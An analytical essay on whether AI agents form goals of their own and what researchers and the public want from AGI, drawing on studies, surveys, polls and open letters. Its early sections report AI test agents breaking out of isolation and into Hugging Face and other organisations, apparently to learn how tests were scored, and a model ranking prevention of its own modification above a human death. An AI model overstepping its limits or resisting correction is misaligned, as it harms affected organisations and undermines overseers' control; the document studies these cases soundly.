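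Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an agent leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while people supervise it, correct its course and approve the results. For example, a researcher might ask why a new model has become worse at arithmetic, and the agent would decide which versions to compare and which tests to run. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous. It used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but even a much higher percentage would measure autonomy on tasks that people had delegated.

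The summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* infers from the 26 per cent figure that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as whether to release a model. The paper's detailed account does not support this. It describes decision-making as the part of research that companies have delegated least, with people still setting the direction and approving the most consequential steps. The inference confuses leading a task with choosing which tasks are worth doing.

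The amount of work agents do is also poor evidence of self-direction. By November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. That ratio could increase tenfold without any agent choosing a research question. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the company said that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". The person may have spent very little time on this, but they still decided what the project was for.

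Agents are getting better at proposing experiments, and companies may soon let them choose the questions too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests tracking this shift by how much computing power agents can use at their own discretion. Access to a lot of computing power would not by itself make an agent self-directed. A pattern of choices that served an aim other than the company's would be stronger evidence. But this pattern would become harder to notice as agents chose more of the questions, because people would know less about why each project began.

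The research figures therefore support the second grade of autonomy, choosing sub-goals, but not the third, originating goals.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel no one had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

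One interpretation is that the agents pursued an assigned goal too far. They were taking a test, and knowing how it will be scored helps in getting a high score. The break-in would then be a harmful sub-goal, like collecting passwords to raise sales. The agents could also have coordinated without a shared purpose of their own, because they were all taking part in the same evaluation and information that helped one was likely to help the others.

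The other interpretation is that the agents have a general tendency to find out how tasks are scored, whether or not this helps. Training could produce this tendency because it rewards models for high scores on a huge number of tasks. No one would have assigned the agents this aim, so if they pursued it in many unrelated tasks and ignored their limits to do so, it would be an early form of self-direction.

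The first interpretation fits METR's judgement well and requires fewer assumptions. However, METR had to infer the motive from what the agents did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its actions. Researchers could help distinguish the two interpretations by telling agents exactly how a test is scored. Agents that sought this information only to do well would then have no reason to look for it, while agents with a more general aim might still investigate the scoring or continue after the test had ended.

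The answer would also affect what developers should do. Clearer limits and better-designed tests might be enough to correct a bad sub-goal, but they would do less about an aim produced by training, because it would reappear whenever the limits were weak.

Hugging Face was one of several targets in 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* counts incidents involving all the leading AI companies, including attempts to hack government websites. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. These cases make it unlikely that the July attack on Hugging Face resulted from a fault in only one model. They do not show that the agents had goals of their own, because training that rewarded results more reliably than restraint could explain why different companies' agents exceeded their limits.

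### Consistent preferences

People with their own goals usually have fairly stable preferences, so researchers have looked for preferences in models. In these studies, a preference is a consistent tendency to choose one thing over another, which a model could have without feeling anything.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. In their formula, the probability that a model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

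Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is its variance, or how much it varies from one answer to the next. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the average utilities are 1.5 and 0.5 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better one set of utilities predicts all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

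Larger models' choices were more coherent and contained fewer cycles, such as choosing a parrot over a kayak, the kayak over some money, and the money over the parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

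Developers probably did not intend some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers calculated these rates from many separate choices. They write that the model might deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly.

The larger models were also less inclined to choose futures in which their preferences had changed. This finding is the most relevant to self-direction, which involves keeping one's goals, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it does not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. They also found that different models' preferences became more alike as the models improved, and suggest that this is because companies train them on much of the same text. If so, the preferences emerged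 without anyone choosing them, but they are not goals that each model formed for itself.

### How stable the preferences are

Forcing a model to choose can make its preferences look firmer than they are. A model with a slight tendency to answer "A" may do so nearly every time, even though it would choose "indifferent" if it could. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could answer "indifferent".

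Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions about values and changed only the layout, for instance by reversing the order of the answers. This often shifted the average answer by more than the typical difference between countries. A researcher who used only one layout could easily mistake its effect for the model's values.

*Utility Engineering* had already found that the preferences persisted despite several superficial changes, including rewording and translation. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, agree that rewording alone has little effect, but find that the surrounding task has a large one. They asked five models to choose between outcomes either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

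The broad order of preferences hardly changed across contexts. On average, the correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For example, the models still ranked saving a life above receiving money. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The relative values of outcomes also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio between their values across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

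Some of the largest shifts involved human life and the model's own preservation. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. If a person's view on this question, and not just their wording, changed with the format, that person would not have a settled view.

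The models may have been predicting what a student or a video-maker would write. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether the context changed a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wanted. In either case, a preference measured in one context does not reliably predict what the model will choose in another. The most capable of the five models was the most sensitive to context, so the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models does not imply that those models have one fixed set of values.

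### From choices to behaviour

A preference matters more if it affects how a model does other work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and found them coherent, as Mazeika and colleagues had. They then asked each model to write essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

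Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because their work won 76.8 per cent of the time when they were urged to make an effort. A person who cared about saving whales, by contrast, would probably try harder if winning meant more money for whales.

Zhou and Ackerman also offered to fund plainly harmful causes, and the resulting work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Values can therefore affect a model's effort, but developers probably trained these values into it on purpose.

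Other studies complicate this result. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Preferences may therefore affect a model's persistence but not the quality of a short piece of its writing. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences models showed when answering questions with their choices in games. In the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, every model earned more for itself than its answers predicted.

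Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, got around this problem by having 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when they were creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The preferences were often strong. A model would typically choose the most popular kind of question over the least popular 97 per cent of the time.

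Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because training does not easily explain them. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, yet the models tend to avoid them. But people have written a great deal about hating tedious work, and models could have picked up the same tendency from that writing rather than forming it independently.

These are nonetheless the best evidence that models have preferences that no one assigned and that appear across tasks. A preference for short lists over long ones is far from a goal. It affects which of two offered tasks a model accepts, but does not lead the model to look for a third or make a plan.

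### Agents without a task

The most direct way to look for self-chosen goals is to give an agent no task. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, running six models three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the software passed the agent's final message from each cycle to the next as a private note. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but could not otherwise act on the outside world.

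They divided into three groups:

- Seven of the 18 agents started projects. One studied ant colonies, invented an algorithm that marks bad routes with "negative pheromones", wrote a program to test it and then looked for mistakes in the program.
- Four ran experiments on themselves. One predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending the operator a message, but began by reading its notes instead.
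- Seven wrote philosophy about their own nature, on subjects such as whether an agent that exists in cycles remains the same agent.

The group a run fell into depended largely on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, produced projects, and all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only xAI's Grok 4 appeared in all three groups. None of the agents asked for greater abilities or tried to keep running past the end of its session.

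The agents that started projects were following an instruction to choose something to do. Their prompt described each agent as designed for "continuous exploration", allowed it to do what it wanted, and included the instruction that it "must proactively choose what to explore". Each of these agents then adopted an aim that no one had suggested, kept it for several cycles and changed its plans as it went, which made it look self-directed.

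The operator also influenced some runs. When one agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. Another agent took up the theme of finite time after the operator mentioned being mortal. Szeider also set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, which tends to make repeated runs similar. The consistency may partly reflect these settings, although Grok 4 varied even with randomness set to zero.

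Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for the behaviour is training on human text. A model told that it is an autonomous agent without a task may continue a familiar kind of story about machines. Training on assigned work could similarly explain the projects, since a model trained to produce software and reports may produce them without a request.

Agents' descriptions of their own experience are particularly weak evidence. Szeider gave each model the record of an agent's run as if it were the model's own, and asked it to rate its experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human-like). The same record could receive a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. GPT-5 gave its own runs a 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 8.3 for its own. The ratings depended heavily on which model answered, so they are a poor guide to what happened during a run.

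Anthropic observed something similar in 2025, when it let two copies of Claude talk to each other with little instruction. The conversations usually turned to consciousness, and then often to gratitude and spiritual themes. A small tendency can produce a result like this, because each copy's reply becomes the other's prompt. If every reply made the conversation 20 per cent more spiritual, it would be more than 200 times as spiritual after 30 replies. The initial tendency could come from training that encouraged a warm and reflective manner, without either copy having spirituality as a goal.

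Wang and colleagues also told their models that they had some "free time", and in some sessions gave them tools to run commands and search the web. They used what the models wrote to create questions that would call for similar answers. When they mixed these with real questions from Quora, nearly every model preferred the created questions. This shows that a model's free writing is related to its later choices and is not just an effect of one prompt. But it may only mean that a model tends to pick questions that call for the text it was already most likely to write.

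In ordinary use, agents wait for people to reply, and Anthropic reports that Claude's working sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time idle for this reason. The software normally runs the model only when there is something to answer, so the idle time does not prove that the model lacks aims. For the model to start work unasked, the software would have to change too.

A better experiment would leave out the instruction to explore, then check whether the agent kept returning to the same project across ordinary tasks and continued it after being told to stop. An agent that turns to philosophy only when it has nothing else to do should drop the subject immediately.

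### How far current systems have got

There is clear evidence that current agents have the first two grades of autonomy. They carry out assigned goals, though not always as well as they could, and they choose sub-goals, including some their developers would have forbidden.

The evidence for the third grade is much weaker. Models have some unassigned preferences, and they can invent a project when invited to. None of these studies found an agent that started a project unasked and continued it after being told to stop. An assigned goal is enough to explain the July attack, though an unassigned aim might have overridden a limit.

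Part of the reason may be that an aim a model forms during use lasts only as long as the conversation or the notes that the software keeps, while an aim it acquires in training is stored in the network and can affect everything it does. Continual learning, which companies want because it would make agents better at their jobs, would also let an agent carry its own aims from one job to the next.

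## What AI researchers want

Surveys of AI researchers rarely include a direct question about whether they want AGI. Most include questions about what the field should put first, how fast it should move, or whether AGI is inevitable, and a researcher who wants AGI could give any answer to these. Open letters and career choices provide other evidence, but people sign letters and accept jobs for many reasons.

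### Putting AGI second

The most quoted result comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, and 475 people replied. About two-thirds worked mainly at universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. Roughly a fifth of all respondents were students, and more than half were in North America.

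When AAAI asked respondents to compare two priorities, 77 per cent put "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" first and 23 per cent chose "the direct pursuit of AGI". TechSpot reported that only 23 per cent were "focused on" pursuing AGI, which makes it sound as if AAAI had asked what people worked on.

A researcher can put risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI and still want AGI. She might hope to see it in her lifetime, but only if it is safe. A colleague who thinks AGI is a fantasy and wants better medical software would choose the same priority. Beliefs about feasibility could also affect the answer. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who believes this may consider pursuing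 AGI directly a waste of effort for now, without objecting to AGI itself.

Another answer in the same survey suggests that many of the 77 per cent who put risk and benefit first do not reject AGI. According to TechSpot, 70 per cent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place. If the same people answered both questions, at least 77 + 70 − 100 = 47 per cent of respondents belong to both groups, which is about 61 per cent of those who put risk and benefit first. However, RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either did not support a halt or thought that no one could enforce it. Some of the 70 per cent might therefore welcome a halt if they thought it could be enforced.

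Respondents were also keen on human-level reasoning, one of the main ingredients of AGI. When AAAI asked whether research on machine reasoning should focus on it, 47 per cent called this essential and another 41.6 per cent valuable. Slightly more people valued reasoning within particular fields, such as medicine or law, so their enthusiasm was not specific to general ability.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, so these percentages do not describe all 475 of them. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, reports that 36 per cent answered the questions on public perceptions of AI. If interest in the AGI questions was similar, between about 150 and 260 people answered them. Random error in a group that size is 5 to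 7 percentage points, far too little to reverse a result of 77 to 23. The larger uncertainty is whether those who answered the AGI questions have the same views as those who skipped them.

### The preferred pace

In its 2023 survey of 2,778 published researchers, AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 34.7 per cent preferred slower progress, 26.9 per cent the current speed and 38.4 per cent faster progress. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, 15.6 per cent chose "much faster", three times as many as chose "much slower".

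No option had a majority. The median respondent preferred the current speed of progress.

The best score on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results now rises faster than it did in October 2023, when 61.6 per cent of the researchers wanted progress to be no faster than it was then. If they still want the same absolute pace, most of them should think that AI now moves too fast. But they may have changed their minds, since some people who were cautious in 2023 now use AI agents every day.

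A more recent poll suggests researchers have become more cautious. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech reports that almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) adds in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, so at least a tenth must have wanted to stop it.

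Random error in a sample of 103 is about 10 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 35 per cent to more than half. Differences between the two surveys might explain it. Cybernews is a news outlet, and AI Impacts surveyed 27 times as many people. Cybernews asked about frontier systems, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. A researcher might want slower progress at the frontier but faster progress in medical imaging. The Cybernews poll took place less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when the dangers of advanced AI were in the news. The poll is reasonable evidence that many researchers now want to slow down, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many.

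More of the Cybernews respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good (48.5 per cent) than expected it to be bad (29.1 per cent). Yet 63.7 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These views are compatible, since a person can expect AI to turn out well and still want it developed more slowly because of the risk.

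### Expecting AGI and wanting it

Researchers who think AGI is coming do not necessarily want it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". Of those who replied, 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent did neither. The team did not define AGI, so those who agreed may have been expecting very different machines.

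The UCL team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. In June 2024 it emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and analysed 4,260 replies. Just over three-quarters of these researchers worked at universities or research organisations.

This is a very large sample, but it includes only 4.3 per cent of the 99,516 people who received the email. (The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey.) The 51 per cent who agreed make up 2 per cent of everyone invited. Without any assumptions about the people who did not reply, the true level of agreement among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if none of the others agreed, to 98 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows that a large number of replies cannot make up for a low response rate. O'Donovan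 and colleagues assume that their respondents were not perfectly typical, because people interested in such questions are more likely to answer.

The UCL team also asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to agree. According to Tech Brew (2025), they were also more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

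There are at least two possible explanations for this. People who want AGI may find it easier to believe that it will arrive. Or people who think AGI will arrive whatever anyone does may see less reason to support a delay, in which case some researchers who favour speed would change their minds if they thought governments could stop it. The survey results cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, because everyone answered only once, at the same time.

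### What worries researchers

Only 3 per cent of the UCL respondents named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), other misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to think of AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people use it.

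The 3 per cent depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for keeping AI aligned with human values and under control (4 per cent), for superintelligent or sentient systems (2 per cent) and for people losing their agency or sense of meaning (1 per cent). If these also count as worries about very advanced AI, the total rises to 10.4 per cent, about the same as for malicious use. The true total may be a little lower because the team could put one answer in up to three categories.

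A person's main worry is also a poor guide to which dangers she takes seriously. A driver may worry mostly about being late and still think a fatal crash is possible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. That is a fair criticism of the precise figures, but asking only for researchers' main worry hides their other worries.

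Very few UCL respondents mentioned pace. The speed of AI development was the main worry of 1.6 per cent, and 1 per cent worried most that progress would stall. Researchers may give an opinion about the best speed when surveyed but otherwise not think about it much. The answers date from the summer of 2024, before AI companies sold agents widely.

Many researchers see both large risks and large benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who classed 40.9 per cent as ambivalent, meaning they saw both as high, and only 20.6 per cent as simply positive. Ambivalence would explain why so many of AAAI's respondents put risk and benefit ahead of AGI but did not want to stop research on it.

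### Who should control it

Researchers agree more about who should control AI than about how fast to build it. TechSpot reports that 82 per cent of AAAI's respondents thought AGI should be publicly owned if private organisations develop it. Most of the UCL respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities, and two-thirds wanted the people who create AI systems to be responsible for the systems' effects. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts also found that they wanted more regulation.

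Someone can therefore want AGI and still object to how companies are now building it. For example, a researcher might welcome a publicly owned system in 2035 but oppose the same system in 2029 if one company owned it.

Researchers agree less about what should replace company control. Most of the UCL respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, which usually means that anyone can download and change them. Public ownership is different, since a government could own a model and keep it secret. Open models would be easier for criminals to misuse, and malicious use was the UCL respondents' most common worry. The UCL team did not define "open source", so some respondents may have meant publishing research rather than releasing a model.

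The UCL respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education when asked how governments should change their funding, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. One complained that AI helps with intellectual tasks, "while I want AI to do my laundry, cleaning, etc".

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the survey, found that researchers wanted to involve the public "downstream, not upstream". In other words, they would consult people about how to use AI but not about which kinds to build. Under that approach, researchers and companies would decide whether to build AGI before anyone asked the public.

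### Open letters

People with strong views can state them more directly in an open letter. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and many people from outside the field. Because the statement covers only superintelligence, someone could sign it and still want a machine that matches people at most cognitive work.

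Staff at AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It began with more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research and Meta AI's chief scientist, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. A day later, PCWPlus reported 1,171 signatures in *A mesterséges intelligencia fejlesztésének lassításáért könyörögnek a kutatók*, a Hungarian article whose title means that researchers are begging for AI development to slow down.

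The letter's signatories made a milder request, that the US government support an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Someone who wanted development to continue at full speed for now, but also wanted a reliable way to slow it later, could have signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that its signatories fear losing control of the pace, but weaker evidence that they want to slow down immediately.

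Signatures can't show what share of staff support the letter, because there is no record of who chose not to sign. If 20,000 people at these companies could have signed, the 1,171 who did would be about 6 per cent of them. The others may have disagreed, agreed but feared for their careers, or never seen the letter, so support among the whole staff could be anywhere from 6 to 100 per cent. A survey at least lets people record their disagreement.

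People's decisions to sign also depend on who else has signed. An engineer may feel safer signing, or find it harder to refuse, once her chief executive has signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, which could have discouraged some of his staff. He largely agreed, though, and said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to slow down.

Still, the letter shows that some insiders also want the ability to slow AI down. More than 1,100 people who work for the companies involved, some of them very senior, said publicly that AI's capabilities might soon outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them.

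### Why people build what they would rather delay

Some of the signatories lead companies that are racing to build more capable systems. They may be insincere, but there is another explanation. Imagine two companies that each choose whether to slow down or race, and rate the results for themselves as follows:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 1 |
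| The company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives a company a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Each company therefore races regardless of what it expects the other to do. Both end up with 2, although they would prefer the 3 they could get by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position can sincerely want a slowdown but never begin one alone.

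A binding agreement between the two companies would solve the problem, which may be why the signatories addressed a government. Altman said a slowdown must not "feel like collusion among the frontier labs", since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. The real situation differs from the table in at least one way. A company that thought its own next model might cause a disaster would have reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

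Individual researchers face a similar choice. An engineer who leaves an AI company delays AGI very little, because the company will hire someone else. If she thinks AGI is inevitable, she may decide she can do more good by staying and working on safety. She is then choosing what she thinks is best given what everyone else is doing, and she might want something very different for the whole industry.

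### What researchers work on

Researchers' actions suggest more support for AGI than their survey answers do. In *New Survey*, a report on a 2023 survey of experts on AI safety and governance, GovAI said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the stated goal of building AGI. It also counted Microsoft and Meta as "AGI labs" because they did similar research, such as training very large general-purpose models.

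Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 45 AGI projects in 2017, and Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum counted 72 in 2020. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. The number of projects is also a poor measure of how many researchers want AGI, since one project might be a single programmer and another a company with hundreds of scientists.

Since then, much of the field has moved towards the largest projects. AAAI's report says that more and more AI researchers work in companies because companies have the computing hardware. A scientist who wants to study how large models reason may need thousands of chips, and the organisations that own them often aim to build AGI. These companies also pay very well. Joining one is therefore only weak evidence that a researcher shares its mission.

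Some academics disapprove of the move to industry. One AAAI respondent wrote that students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now". But an academic career is not good evidence that someone opposes AGI, because some people stay at universities to teach or to choose their own research topics, and others stay because no company has made them an offer.

The move to companies also affects the surveys, because AAAI and the UCL team both heard mainly from academics, while a small number of companies do most of the work on the most advanced models. Company researchers in the UCL survey were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main concern: 7 per cent did, compared with 4 per cent of university researchers.

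### Whether few researchers seek AGI

Around 2000, when talk of thinking machines could damage a career, hardly any AI researchers were trying to build AGI. Whether that is still true depends on what counts as trying to build AGI.

| Meaning of "seeks AGI" | Nearest evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the direct pursuit of AGI first | AAAI | 23% |
| Wants AI progress to be faster | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 38% |
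| Opposes halting AGI research until it is fully safe | AAAI, as TechSpot reports | 70% |
| Thinks a focus on human-level reasoning is valuable or essential | AAAI | 89% |

If seeking AGI means putting it first, a large minority of researchers seek it. The UCL team found that 165,226 people had written AI papers in about four years. If 23 per cent of them put AGI first, that would be about 38,000 people. AAAI's respondents may not be typical, but even 2 per cent would be more than 3,000. If contributing to AGI also counts, most researchers seek it, since they want to build one of its parts. The old claim that few researchers seek AGI is therefore wrong today if "few" means a handful, and right only if "few" means less than half and seeking AGI means putting it first.

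The share of researchers who want AGI may have little effect on whether anyone builds it. A company with enough capable staff, computing power and money does not need the approval of the rest of the profession. The three-quarters of researchers who would put something else first could delay AGI by refusing to work on it or by persuading governments to restrict it.

Some researchers think the whole field should stop treating AGI as its goal. *Position: Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) argues that the term is so contested that it makes good goals harder to choose. One problem it describes is an "illusion of consensus", in which people appear to share an aim because they use the same word for different things. The UCL question about inevitability could have this effect, because it left AGI undefined. The paper recommends setting more goals and making them more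 specific. For example, a team could aim to detect a particular cancer earlier, and others could judge whether that was worth doing and whether the team had succeeded. Someone could accept this objection to AGI as a goal without thinking that AGI is impossible or dangerous.

### Goals of its own

None of these surveys asked whether researchers want a machine that sets its own goals. Field's survey comes closest, because he asked 111 experts when to build AGI and what they expected advanced AI to be like. Most were academics who had published at NeurIPS, and about 10 per cent of the people he emailed took part.

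Field asked respondents when we should build AGI and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. He found little agreement, even among people who did the same kind of work. Most AI safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Field writes that 36 industry professionals preferred rapid development, but at most 18 took part, so he presumably means 36 per cent, or about six people.

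The answers also depend on the demanding definition of AGI that Field gave respondents, which was AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Someone who would be happy to have AI as capable as a competent accountant next year could reasonably want to wait much longer for AI that outperforms the best scientists.

Thirty-seven per cent of the experts agreed that "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems. These predictions do not show what the experts want, since a person may expect self-directed machines and dread them.

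But Field found that experts who expected AI to remain a tool tended to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted it soon rated their agreement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. The experts keenest on AGI were therefore mostly picturing something that people could control. Their enthusiasm is not evidence that they want a self-directed machine, and it might weaken if they expected one.

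Field suspects that unfamiliarity with safety research explains much of the difference. Among people who knew the idea of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, 29 per cent expected AI to remain a tool, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the fear may have come first. Field gave respondents short texts about AI risk and their opinions hardly changed, which suggests that a little more information makes little difference. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, so they may not be typical of safety researchers.

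At least one researcher, Goertzel, seems to want self-direction, since he wants AGI built and his definition of it appears to require self-direction. To find out how many researchers agree with him, a survey could describe two systems that are equally good at every task. One does nothing until someone gives it a goal, and the other also takes up its own projects and may refuse to drop them. Respondents would say which, if either, they would want anyone to build. Since the systems have the same abilities, respondents who chose the first would not be choosing less capable AI.

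## What the public wants

Public opinion on AGI involves three separate questions: whether people think AI is developing too fast, whether they want anyone to build human-level or superhuman AI, and whether they want machines to have aims or standing of their own. People who think AI is developing too fast may still want AGI later, with better safeguards. Others might welcome a superhuman machine that did only what people asked. Pollsters ask about pace far more often than about building such machines, and they rarely ask about machines' own aims.

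The polls below all covered the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. China and India together have more than eight times the US population, and American majorities are no evidence of what people there want.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

In February 2026, 63 per cent of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Another 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow, and 16 per cent were not sure. In a May YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 71 per cent said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a poll published in October by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent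 "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The results from February and October are less alike than they look. In Pew's February poll, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, or 75 per cent if people who were not sure are excluded. The October answers add up to 99 per cent, so nearly everyone gave an opinion. People without a firm view may have picked "about right" in October because they had to pick something. Some Americans may also have become more comfortable with the pace, but this seems less likely, because little in the news that summer, which included the attack on Hugging Face, would have reassured them.

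The public's unease about AI's effects predates the summer's incidents, and it also changed little after them. In March, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A September release, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the figure at 53 per cent.

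Opinion can divide along party lines even when the overall totals stay stable. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said this. President Trump had publicly opposed slowing down by then, and some Republicans may have adopted his view. Different organisations ran the polls, so their methods could explain part of the change.

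The pattern by age is even less consistent. In the May poll, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to call the pace too fast, at 79 per cent. In October, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60.

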